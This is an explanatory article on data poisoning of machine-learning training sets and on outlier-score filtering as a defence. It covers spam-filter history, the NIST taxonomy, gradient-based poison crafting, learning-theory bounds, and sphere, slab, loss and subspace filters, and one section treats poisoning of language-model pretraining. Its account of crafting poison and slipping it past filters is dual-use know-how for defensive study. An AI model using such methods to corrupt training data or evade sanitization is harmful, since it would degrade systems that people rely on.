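# Data poisoning of training sets and filtering by outlier score before training

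## What data poisoning and outlier filtering are

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to make a machine-learning model behave badly. Outlier filtering, a common defence, scores each record by how unusual it looks compared with the rest of the data and removes the highest-scoring records before training. It assumes that harmful records also look unusual. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) identify the same assumption as the basis of this family of defences in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The assumption is often right, but an attacker who knows about the filter has good reason to make harmful records look ordinary.

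### How outsiders come to write training data

A classifier is a program that sorts things into classes: email into spam and legitimate mail ("ham"), or software into harmful and harmless. Nobody writes its rules by hand. A training set supplies examples, each one a record with features (the words in an email, the size of a file) and a label (the right answer), and a learning algorithm searches a family of possible rules for one that makes few errors on them. In the usual formulation, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, set out, the algorithm picks the rule *f* that minimises

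Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λρ(*f*),

where the sum runs over all training records, *x* stands for a record's features and *y* for its label, and ℓ is the penalty for answering *f*(*x*) when the label is *y*. The second term penalises complicated rules, with a weight λ, so that the classifier does not simply memorise its examples. Every record contributes to the sum. A record from a stranger pulls on the result just as an honest one does.

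Test accuracy is the share of records held out of training that the finished classifier labels correctly. It predicts performance in use only if the training data and the later data come from the same distribution, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. Poisoning breaks this assumption by changing the training data, so the classifier learns from a different mix of records than the one it later has to classify.

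Outsiders can get data into a training set by ordinary routes. The operator of a spam filter has to retrain it, perhaps weekly, on incoming mail to keep up with new spam, and anyone can send mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno et al., 2008) calls the premise that an attacker can add mail to the training set the contamination assumption, and considers it under different ways of retraining. If the operator retrains on all mail, the attacker's mail is included. If users label the mail by hand, they will correctly label the attacker's messages as spam, and the messages will enter the training set with that label. If the operator retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker may still be able to get messages in by writing ones that the current filter misclassifies.

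Malware classifiers are similarly exposed. Attackers can submit files to the shared platforms where security firms collect samples, but they don't control the labels, which come from antivirus signatures or some other outside method. For larger models, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists web scraping, open datasets and third-party data vendors as routes for poisoned data, and adds that the volume makes it impractical to inspect every record. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) notes that many organisations use sources they cannot vouch for because they cannot afford to gather and label their own data. The survey also mentions a group of extremists who submitted wrongly labelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search.

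### What an attacker wants, controls and knows

Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning by its goal. In an *indiscriminate* attack, the attacker wants as many errors as possible on ordinary test data. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants errors on particular inputs chosen beforehand. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends spam containing the names of rival firms and their products, so that the victim's filter learns to block the rivals' bids. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker adds training records that carry a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, and a label of the attacker's choosing. The classifier learns to connect the two, so it later gives that label to any input with the trigger and classifies other inputs normally. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) instead counts backdoors as a kind of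 targeted attack.

Indiscriminate attacks are the main subject here. They lower ordinary test accuracy, so it can be used to measure both the damage and the repair. Targeted and backdoor attacks barely change test accuracy, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) gives this as the reason targeted attacks are harder to detect. Vassilev and colleagues grant that monitoring usually reveals indiscriminate poisoning, but by then the operator already has a bad classifier, possibly in service. Filtering before training is still needed for this reason, and because a fall in accuracy doesn't identify which records caused it.

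Attackers also differ in what they can change. Some can insert whole records that they made themselves. Others can change only the labels, which is called *label flipping*. This requires no knowledge of the classifier, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may have to alter a large share of the data to do much harm. The submitter of malware samples controls the features but not the labels, which is called *clean-label* poisoning.

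The most important limit on an attacker's power is the *contamination rate*, the share of records in the data that are bad. Studies differ in whether they divide by all records or only the clean ones. Nelson and colleagues describe 101 attack messages added to 10,000 others as 1% control, so they divide by all the messages, including the attack. The choice hardly matters at such low rates, but it does at high ones, where poison that makes up 30% of all records equals 43% of the clean ones.

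Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack *white-box* if the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the design of the model, and *black-box* if the attacker knows little or nothing beyond, perhaps, the model's answers to queries. *Gray-box* attacks lie between. For instance, the attacker may train a substitute model on similar data, design poisoned records that harm it, and hope that they also harm the real model. The white-box case is often unrealistic, but it gives a defender the worst case to plan for. In principle it also covers knowledge of the defences. In practice an experimenter may well give the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and none of the filter, which tests the classifier much more severely than the filter. An attacker who chooses poisoned records knowing which filter they must pass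 is a *filter-aware* attacker.

### Poison beside ordinary errors

Most bad records in real data were not put there by an attacker. *Picket* (Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas, 2020), which describes a system for cleaning tables of data, distinguishes random, systematic and adversarial noise. Suppose a telephone company keeps the following table and wants to predict which customers will leave.

| Customer | Contract | True monthly bill | Truly left within a year | Error in the stored table | Kind of noise |
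|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn | monthly | $40 | yes | bill of $57 | random |
| Brandt | yearly | $30 | no | bill of $360 | systematic |
| Costa | yearly | $35 | no | bill of $420 | systematic |
| Diallo | monthly | $45 | no | marked as having left | adversarial |

A clerk mistyped Ahn's bill. This error is *random noise* because it is unrelated to Ahn or to any value in the table and will not recur in the same form. Brandt and Costa have yearly contracts, and an import script wrote the yearly total into the monthly column for every such customer. This error is *systematic noise* because it depends on a value in the record, repeats, and shifts the whole distribution of bills. Diallo is still a customer, but someone who wants the company's predictions to fail changed the label, choosing Diallo because Diallo looks like a typical customer who stays. This is *adversarial noise*, which is called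 data poisoning when it enters the training data.

Liu and colleagues expect random, systematic and adversarial noise to cause different harm. Many models tolerate random noise in training unless the errors are large. Systematic noise does more harm the more the prediction depends on the corrupted feature. Adversarial noise targets the decision boundary, the line at which the classifier switches from one answer to the other.

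The three also differ in how easily a filter can detect them. A bill of $360 stands out if two customers in a thousand have one, but hardly at all if half the customers in the table do. Diallo's features are ordinary, so a score that ignores labels can't pick out that row.

### Filtering before training

An *outlier score* measures how unusual a record is compared with the rest of the data. It may be, for example, the record's distance from the average record or the error a model makes when it predicts one part of the record from the others. A *filter* drops records whose score passes a threshold; security researchers also call this *data sanitization*. The defender scores every record in the data as received, sets the threshold, and drops the records above it. The classifier, called the *downstream model*, then trains on the remaining records and is tested on clean ones. The test records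 have to be clean because learning the corruption would improve a classifier's results on a test set that shared it.

"Pre-training filtering" here means filtering in this order, for a downstream model of any kind. It does not refer specifically to the "pretraining" of language models, their long first stage of learning from text. The filter may still fit a model of its own to compute the scores, as many filters do.

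Researchers usually measure how good an outlier score is by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of bad records caught against the share of clean records lost as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the chance that a randomly picked bad record gets a higher score than a randomly picked clean one. If two bad records score 9 and 4, and three clean ones score 6, 3 and 1, the bad record scores higher in five of the six pairs of one bad and one clean record, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers multiply the AUROC by 100, so the "80 points" of Liu and colleagues correspond to 0.8.

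The AUROC is attractive because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it omits much that matters to the defender. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are poisoned and the filter drops the 5% with the highest outlier scores. It then drops 500 records, at least 400 of them clean, however good the ranking. The AUROC also weights all poisoned records equally, so a filter could have a high AUROC even if it caught 90 that would do little harm and missed the 10 that would move the decision boundary.

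An evaluation therefore also has to measure the downstream model's accuracy and compare it with two baselines. The *clean baseline* is the test accuracy after training on uncorrupted data, and the *unfiltered baseline* is the test accuracy after training on the corrupted data with nothing removed. If the clean baseline is 92% and the unfiltered baseline is 80%, a filter that brings the classifier to 89% has recovered nine of the twelve lost points. Without the clean baseline, 89% could be a full recovery or half of one. The unfiltered baseline is needed to tell whether the attack did any damage, because a filter cannot show much improvement if the attack lowered accuracy by only half a point.

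### From spam filters to the NIST taxonomy

Both the attack and the defence developed in computer security. Early statistical spam filters, known as "Bayesian" filters, counted how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, and combined the counts into a probability that a new message was spam. Around 2004 people began to ask whether spammers could corrupt these counts. Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the attacks in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*. Most only padded a message with innocent words to get it past the filter, and did not depend on corrupting the training data. The exception was a 2004 technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used for both training and testing. The filter's precision, the share of messages classed as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

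Graham-Cumming also devised an attack that flooded the filter with junk messages, each containing one random eight-letter word, to dilute the probability of every real spam word. With 341,700 junk messages, a hundred for every genuine spam message, the share of spam caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. He concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms, though the report by Stern and his co-authors is arguably earlier. The view that such attacks were impractical did not last long. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, with emails that contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. Once users or operators labeled these emails as spam, the filter would treat every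 word in them as somewhat spammy and start to misfile legitimate mail. With 101 such messages added to 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using it.

The figure of 1% somewhat understates how much text the attack added, as Nelson and colleagues pointed out. At 204 messages, or 2%, the dictionary emails contained seven times as many words as all the original mail. They were extreme outliers in length, and a crude filter would have caught them. Nelson and colleagues thought that an attacker could adjust for that, and chose not to pursue the arms race, but they did propose two defences. One tests how training on each message affects the classifier and rejects messages with a large negative impact. The other replaces SpamBayes's fixed thresholds for classing a message as spam or ham with thresholds set from the data.

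Filtering by outlier score took shape in the same years. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues studied anomaly sensors, programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the sensor learns to treat that attack as normal. *Data Sanitization*, a 2007 paper by four of the same five researchers, had already suggested cleaning the data before training. The 2008 method cuts the training traffic (about 500 hours in their experiments) into slices of three to five hours and trains a small model on each slice. Every model then labels every packet as normal or abnormal. A packet's score is the share of models that label it abnormal, optionally weighted toward models trained on more data. Packets that score above a threshold are removed before the final sensor is trained. Cretu and colleagues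 reported a fivefold rise in the average detection rate.

They also acknowledged that the method assumes any one attack is rare and brief, so that it spoils only a few of the small models. An attack that lasts through most of the training period is voted normal. For that case, they proposed that several sites exchange their models of abnormal traffic, reasoning that an attacker would find it hard to blend in at every site at once.

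Barreno and colleagues introduced a vocabulary for these attacks in 2006 and set it out at length in 2010. They classed attacks on three independent axes: whether the attacker influences training, whether the aim is to let hostile inputs through or to block legitimate ones, and whether the attack is targeted or indiscriminate. In the NIST taxonomy, whose March 2025 edition is still current in December 2026, Vassilev and colleagues keep much of this scheme but merge the last two axes for poisoning. They call indiscriminate attacks "availability poisoning" and use the term for a general loss of accuracy, whereas Barreno and colleagues had usually used "availability" to mean false alarms. They class targeted and backdoor poisoning as "integrity" violations. They list sanitization of the training data as a defence against both availability and backdoor poisoning, and add that it works better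 against backdoors when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, and worse when the poisoning is stealthy.

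## Mathematical results on how chosen records damage a classifier

### Two nested optimisation problems

A poisoner cannot edit the classifier directly. The poisoner chooses records, the learner trains on them, and the damage appears only afterwards. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

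choose *D*ₚ to maximise *L*(*D*ᵥ, *ŵ*), where *ŵ* is the *w* that minimises 𝓛(*D*꜀ ∪ *D*ₚ, *w*).

Here *D*꜀ is the set of clean records, *D*ₚ is the set of poisoned records, and *w* is the list of parameters, the numbers that define the classifier's rule. The learner solves the inner problem by minimising the training loss 𝓛 on the mixture. The attacker solves the outer problem by maximising the loss *L* on clean validation records *D*ᵥ, which stand in for future test data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, add two limits. The number of poisoned records can be at most ε times the number of clean ones, and each poisoned record must lie in a permitted set. The application restricts that set (for example, a pixel cannot be brighter than white), and a filter can shrink it further.

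The attacker maximises loss rather than the number of errors because loss changes smoothly when a training record moves slightly, whereas the error count usually stays the same and then jumps.

The poisoned records affect the outer objective only through *ŵ*. To improve a record, the attacker must know how the validation loss would change *after retraining* if the record moved a little. Retraining for every possible move would take far too long, but calculus offers a shortcut. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss with respect to *w* is zero, because no small change in the parameters lowers the loss any more. Moving one poisoned record *x* upsets this balance by an amount that follows from the formula for the loss. The parameters must then shift by just enough to restore it. They shift a long way in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and very little where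 it is steep. Multiplying the shift by the slope of the validation loss gives the gradient that the attacker needs:

d*L*/d*x* = −(∇*L*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ (∂∇𝓛/∂*x*),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to *w* and *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, records how steep or flat each direction is. The attacker moves the record a small step along this gradient, retrains, and repeats. Attackers usually fix the label in advance and adjust only the features.

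The formula holds only once training has converged, and *H* has a row for every parameter, which makes the method hard to use on neural networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore compute the gradient by running the training updates backwards, one at a time, so that they don't have to store the whole sequence. No efficient method is likely to find the most damaging poison in general. As *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) notes, the two-level problem is strongly NP-hard, and it usually has many local maxima even when the training problem has a single minimum. The damage from any known attack is therefore a lower bound on the damage possible, and a failed attack is weak evidence that a classifier is safe.

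Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, made the first attack of this kind on a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM places its boundary to leave a wide gap, the margin, between the classes, and it penalises records that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Records well clear of the margin do not affect the boundary. The others satisfy exact equations at the end of training, which Biggio and colleagues used to calculate how the boundary changes when one record moves. Their attack copies a record from one class, gives it the other class's label, and moves it in the direction that increases the validation loss until the loss stops rising. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 clean training records, one poisoned record raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they show, much more than flipping its label alone did.

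The 2012 attack on support vector machines was new in using the gradient with respect to a training record's features. Researchers had already poisoned spam filters and simple anomaly detectors, and *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) had studied corrupted labels on the same classifier.

### Why distant records pull harder

Biggio and colleagues found that the validation error surface was unbounded for a linear SVM, which has a straight boundary. The model's linear structure explains why the poisoned record kept moving outwards until it reached the edge of the region they allowed.

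A linear model computes a score *w*·*x* + *b* and classifies by its sign. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) uses the fact that a record's contribution to the gradient for *w* is its feature vector *x* multiplied by the slope of the loss at that record. If two records have the same slope and one is twice as far from the origin, its contribution is twice as large. With squared loss, the slope also grows with the size of the error, so the contribution grows roughly with the square of the distance. With the SVM's hinge loss, the slope is the same for every record on the wrong side and zero for records safely on the right side. Distance alone therefore does not harm an SVM, and a harmful record must also carry the label of the opposite side.

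In a small example, the training set has one feature and two classes of 100 clean records each, normally distributed with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1. The learner computes the mean of each labelled class and assigns a new record to the class with the nearer mean, so the boundary lies midway between the two means. On clean data the boundary is at 0, and 15.9% of new records fall on the wrong side. An attacker then adds records labelled positive.

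| Added records, all labelled positive | Mean of the positive class | Boundary | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0 | 15.9% |
| ten ordinary negatives, averaging −1 | 0.82 | −0.09 | 16.0% |
| ten at −20 | −0.91 | −0.95 | 25.4% |
| one at −192 | −0.91 | −0.95 | 25.4% |
| eleven at −20 | −1.08 | −1.04, with the sides swapped | 73.2% |

The second and third rows both add ten mislabeled records, equal to 5% of the clean data, and differ only in where those records lie. The positive mean is a sum divided by a count, and ten records at −20 subtract 200 from a sum that was 100. A single record at −192 subtracts almost as much and has the same effect, so limiting the number of poisoned records gives little protection unless something also limits their distance.

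The mislabelled ordinary records also do little damage because the clean boundary already minimises the error, and the error curve is flat near its minimum. In this example, shifting the boundary by a small amount *s* adds about 0.12*s*² to the error, so a shift of 0.09 adds a tenth of a percentage point. By contrast, the eleventh record at −20 pulls the positive mean below the negative one, so the classifier labels low values positive and high values negative. However, filtering by almost any outlier score would remove records at −20 first.

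### Random flips and malicious errors

The gap between the second and third rows has a counterpart in learning theory, the study of how much data a learner needs to find a good rule. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied training labels that are each wrong with probability η, independently of the record and of all other errors. They proved that, for any η below one half, a learner with enough records can still get arbitrarily close to the right rule.

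The argument needs little more than counting. Suppose that a rule has true error *d*, meaning that it differs from the right rule on a share *d* of records. It disagrees with the noisy data in two cases: where it is wrong and the label is right, which happens at rate *d*(1 − η), and where it is right and the label is wrong, at rate (1 − *d*)η. Together these make

η + *d*(1 − 2η).

Because η is below one half, this rate is lowest when *d* is zero. The right rule disagrees with the data at rate η, and every rule with error above *e* disagrees at a rate at least *e*(1 − 2η) higher. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong. The right rule then disagrees with 10% of the data, and a rule with a true error of 20% disagrees with 26%. The learner only has to collect enough records to see the difference and pick the rule with the fewest disagreements. If *N* rules are in the running and the learner accepts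 a probability δ of failure,

2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (*e*²(1 − 2η)²)

records suffice. Random flips thus cost data but do not limit the final accuracy. At a flip rate of 40%, the bound is 25 times what it would be at zero.

The two-class example behaves the same way. If random label flips affect both classes at rate η, the means of the labelled classes move from ±1 to ±(1 − 2η), and their midpoint stays at 0. The boundary moves only because of sampling error in the means.

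Angluin and Laird prove this result only for cases where the right rule is among the candidates and the noise does not change the features. They also prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general, although they give an efficient method for one important family of logical formulas.

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) studied an attacker who can replace each training record, with probability η, by anything. The attacker knows the correct rule, the distributions and the state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below *e* on each class if η is *e*/(1 + *e*) or more, however much data and computing time it has.

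For the proof they construct two situations that look identical to the learner. Set *e* to 10% and consider four kinds of record, *u*, *v*, *w* and *x*. Under rule A, *u* and *v* are positive and *w* and *x* negative. Under rule B, *w* and *v* are positive and *u* and *x* negative. The rules thus disagree only on *u* and *w*, which are rare:

| | Clean positives | Attacker adds, labelled positive | Clean negatives | Attacker adds, labelled negative |
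|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A is right | 90 *v*, 10 *u* | 10 *w* | 90 *x*, 10 *w* | 10 *u* |
| Rule B is right | 90 *v*, 10 *w* | 10 *u* | 90 *x*, 10 *u* | 10 *w* |

In both rows the learner receives 90 *v*, ten *u* and ten *w* as positives, and 90 *x*, ten *u* and ten *w* as negatives, so it cannot tell from the data which rule is right. If it picks A and B is right, it gets 10% of each class wrong. Calling both *u* and *w* positive halves the average error over the two classes, but the learner still gets 10% of the negatives wrong. Kearns and Li measure error on each class separately, so their bound still applies.

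The attacker here controls ten of every 110 records, or 9.1% of the total, which is *e*/(1 + *e*). As a share of the clean records, the contamination is *e*, or 10%. Poisoned records equal to 10% of the clean data can therefore prevent a classifier from achieving an error below 10%.

Random flips at the same rate could not produce this confusion, because they would mislabel about one *u* in eleven and the majority label for *u* would still be right. The attacker instead puts all the false labels on the two rare kinds of record, where ten false labels are enough to match ten true ones.

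The bound applies to every family of rules that contains two rules related like A and B, which is a very weak condition. It is also close to the best possible, since Kearns and Li show that for any finite family, a learner that nearly minimises disagreements with the training set succeeds if the malicious rate is below *e*/4, though finding such a rule may take impractically long. The contrast between malicious and random errors remains standard. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the noise rate as essentially a lower bound on the achievable error in several adversarial models, whereas arbitrarily high accuracy is possible when labels are flipped at random.

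Kearns and Li also show that a learner seeing examples of only one class loses most of its tolerance even to random errors. For most families of rules, if the learner knows only an upper limit on the noise rate, the tolerable rate falls from nearly one half to below *e*/(1 + *e*).

### Which data are vulnerable

Kearns and Li's theorem concerns the worst distribution an opponent could pick, and real data may be less vulnerable. Suya and colleagues studied what makes a dataset easy or hard to poison when the learner is linear and uses no defence. They began with the two-class example above, but their learner minimises hinge loss and its weight *w* can only be +1 or −1. The attacker may place records anywhere between −*u* and +*u*.

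They proved that the best poison always sits at the two ends of the permitted range: records at −*u* labelled positive, records at +*u* labelled negative, or a mixture of the two. It does damage in one of two ways. Either it shifts the boundary by some distance *s*, or it makes the reversed classifier, with *w* = −1, the cheaper one for the learner. If the class means are 2*m* apart, the standard deviation is σ, and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, the resulting test error is

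- ½Φ((*s* − *m*)/σ) + ½Φ((−*s* − *m*)/σ) if the boundary shifts,
- Φ(*m*/σ) if the classifier reverses.

In the worked example, with *m* = σ = 1 and poison at 5% of the clean records, the largest shift in the offset *b* while *w* stays at +1 is about 0.13, which raises the error only from 15.9% to 16.1%. Placing the poison farther away doesn't increase this shift, because the hinge loss has the same slope for every record on the wrong side, and the poison affects *b* only through that slope. However, the training loss from keeping *w* = +1 grows with *u*. Once the attacker can place records at about ±31, the reversed classifier has the lower training loss, and the error rises to 84%. The learner that compares means already had an error of 25% with the same number of records at −20, so vulnerability depends on the learner as well as the data.

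Three quantities govern these formulas: the separation of the classes, their spread, and the size of the permitted set. For data with many features, Suya and colleagues measure all three along the direction *w* of the clean classifier. They also derive an upper bound on the damage. The poisoned classifier minimises the loss on the mixture, so its loss there cannot exceed the clean classifier's loss on the same mixture. It follows that

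test error ≤ (clean loss) + ε · ℓ(Size),

where Size is the width of the permitted set along *w* and ℓ(Size) is the largest loss that the clean classifier can suffer on a permitted record. Well-separated, compact classes make the first term small, and a narrow permitted set makes the second small. With a wide permitted set the bound easily exceeds 100% and then rules nothing out.

To test whether the same quantities matter in practice, they ran four leading attacks on seven datasets, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean records. The datasets included MNIST (handwritten digits), Adult (census records), Dogfish (pictures of dogs and fish) and Enron (email). The results for a linear SVM under the most effective of the four attacks were as follows:

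| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Increase under attack (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 against 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline records | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

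The same poisoning budget raises error by 2.4 points on one dataset and 33 on another. Clean accuracy does not predict the increase, since the trimmed Enron data have the lowest clean error in the table and the largest increase, while the Adult data have by far the highest clean error and hardly any increase. The two ratios predict the increase much better, although for Adult this depends on Suya and colleagues computing them only on test records that the clean classifier gets right. Over all test records, the ratios for Adult track the final error but not the increase.

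Suya and colleagues acknowledge that seven datasets can establish only a correlation. In another experiment, which comes closer to a causal test, they kept the task fixed (telling trucks from ships in small photographs) and varied the neural network that turned each picture into features. Better networks separated the classes more widely, and poisoning did less damage, with a correlation of −0.98 between the damage and each ratio. Suya and colleagues suggest that a filter works by narrowing the permitted set.

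### How much poison a given bad model needs

Lu and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. They pick a bad model first and ask whether any set of poisoned records would make the learner settle on it. A learner settles where the gradients cancel, so the poison has to supply a gradient equal and opposite to that of the clean data. If *g*(clean) and *g*(poison) are the average gradients at the bad model, and ε is again the amount of poison relative to the clean data, the condition is

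*g*(clean) + ε *g*(poison) = 0.

This removes the inner optimisation problem. With the bad model fixed, the attacker adjusts the poisoned records until the sum is zero, and needs to retrain only once, at the end, to check the result.

For least-squares regression, a method for predicting numbers, poisoned records can supply a gradient of any size if their features and targets have no limits. Any positive amount of poison can therefore produce any model. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, is different. Take a confidently wrong model. The clean records push its weights back towards zero, and only records that the bad model classifies "correctly" push the other way. The strength of that push is distance multiplied by slope, and for logistic loss the slope dies away exponentially as a record moves deeper into its own side. The product peaks at about 0.28 and then declines. No poisoned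 record can contribute more, so the bad model is out of reach unless ε is at least

τ = (push of the clean data against the bad model) / 0.28.

The threshold applies to one bad model, not to the dataset as a whole, so it is less reassuring than it first appears. Suppose that every clean record lies at distance 1 on the correct side of a boundary through the origin. Producing a fully reversed classifier with weight −1 then takes poison equal to 263% of the clean data. A reversed classifier with weight −0.01 makes the same errors with less confidence and takes only 1.8%, but the poisoned records have to lie 128 units from the boundary. As with Suya and colleagues' reversal, a small amount of poison is enough to ruin a linear classifier if nothing limits where the poisoned records can lie.

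For neural networks, adding poison up to the threshold τ is necessary to reach the target model but not sufficient. Lu and colleagues used target models whose parameters another method had corrupted directly, and computed thresholds between 98% and 248% of the clean data on three image collections. When they added that much poison, retraining came close to the targets' poor accuracy. But an attack can do serious harm without reaching its target. Poison at 3% of the clean data lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST by about 23 points, though the threshold for its target model was 115%. Keeping contamination below τ therefore rules out only that target, and the poison can still produce other bad models.

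### Low contamination rates and single targets

Most realistic attackers control very little of the data, so it matters how fast the damage shrinks as the poison rate falls. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves a general form of the flat-minimum effect from the worked example. Here ε is the poisoned share of *all* the data. If the losses are smooth and the clean solution is a proper minimum, the parameters shift in proportion to ε. The loss on clean data generically rises by an amount proportional to ε², so halving the poisoned share cuts that rise by three quarters.

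Their own runs with language models did not follow this rule. The models' performance on clean text worsened roughly as a power of the poison rate, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Such an exponent should not occur under the smoothness assumptions, so some part of the problem must violate them.

Halder and colleagues propose that fractional exponents arise from heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme records carry much of the useful signal. A learner that limits the influence of extreme records has to choose a cut-off, and raising it keeps more of the signal but gives poison more influence. The best cut-off depends on ε, and this dependence produces the fractional exponents. In their solvable model, a form of linear regression, the chance of a value above *t* falls as *t*⁻*q*. The exponent relating damage to ε is 2 − 2/*q* when data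 are plentiful relative to the number of features and *q*/(*q* + 2) when the two grow together. For *q* = 4 these are 1.5 and about 0.67. Halving the poison then removes 65% of the damage in the first case and only 37% in the second, so low rates of poison are more dangerous than the smooth theory implies. Simulations of the regression model match both exponents. Halder and colleagues present the extension to language models as a hypothesis.

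An attacker who targets a single test record can do more damage than an indiscriminate one, because all the poisoned data can be tailored to that record. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that when no rule in the learner's family is perfect, an attacker who controls a share η of the data can force an error that exceeds the best rule's by an amount of order √(*d*η), where *d* measures how rich the family is. For the simplest families (*d* = 1) and η = 1%, this excess is 10%, up to a constant factor. In Kearns and Li's model, where the attacker is indiscriminate, the unavoidable error is of the same order as the poison rate.

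It is also hard to calculate how much targeted poison a particular dataset can withstand. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove that the exact calculation is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, and give a practical method for finding upper and lower bounds. Test records differ widely in how easy they are to poison. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* finds that the clean model alone predicts which ones are easy, and argues that average success rates over randomly chosen targets hide the difference.

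## How outlier scores are computed and turned into a filter

A filter shrinks the region where an attacker can place records, and the outlier score determines the shape of that region. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes filters with a single template. The defender first summarizes the training data, for example by averaging the records in each class. A formula *s*(*x*, *y*) then compares each record with that summary and returns the outlier score.

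### Distance, direction and loss

The simplest score is the distance from a record to its class centroid μ*ᵧ*, the average of all records with the same label *y*:

*s* = ‖*x* − μ*ᵧ*‖.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calls this filter the sphere defence because the remaining records of each class lie inside a sphere. Limiting distance also limits how much a mislabelled record can influence a linear classifier.

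This distance treats all features alike, which weakens it when there are many of them. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels. If each pixel varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, a typical picture would lie about 28 units (the square root of 784) from its centroid. Moving it five units in one direction would raise that only to about 28.4, although five standard deviations is an extreme displacement in that direction. The slab defence of Steinhardt and his co-authors therefore measures only the direction in which the two classes differ:

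*s* = |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (*x* − μ*ᵧ*)|.

The slab filter projects each record onto the line between the two class centroids and keeps the records that lie between two parallel planes. A record can be extreme in every direction perpendicular to that line and still pass, so it makes sense to combine the slab filter with the sphere filter, which limits a record's distance from its centroid in all directions.

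A classifier can also find the relevant direction. The defender trains it on all the data, poison included, and scores each record by its training loss, ℓ(*θ̂*; *x*, *y*), where *θ̂* is the resulting classifier. The loss is high when the classifier confidently predicts a different label, so this score can pick out a mislabelled record whose features are ordinary. But the poison also influences the classifier, and if it moves the boundary far enough, poisoned records get low losses and clean ones get high losses. *Trim*, a defence for models that predict numbers, tries to avoid this. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) describes the procedure, which fits a model to a subset of the data, computes the error on every record, refits on the records with the smallest errors, and repeats until it converges. Trim can still converge on a model that fits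 the poison.

Features in real data also tend to move together. A telephone customer who makes few calls and has a large bill may be unremarkable on each count and very odd on both. A subspace score uses these relations. It finds the *k* directions along which the records spread out most, collects them as the columns of a matrix *V*, and measures what remains of a record after subtracting its components along them:

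*s* = ‖(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)*x*‖.

Koh and colleagues choose the smallest *k* that leaves about 5% of the data's total squared size unexplained. The score is based on the assumption that clean records lie close to this low-rank subspace and poisoned ones lie farther from it. A poisoned record inside the subspace scores zero, however far it is from the rest of the data.

### Neighbours and local density

If a class consists of several separate clumps, its centroid can fall in the empty space between them. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this problem because they require no assumption about the class's shape. A record's score is its distance to the *k*-th nearest other record, often with *k* = 5. This is slower because the defender must compare each record with every reference record. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González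 and colleagues, 2018) also tests versions that compare each record with a random sample of only 20 reference records.

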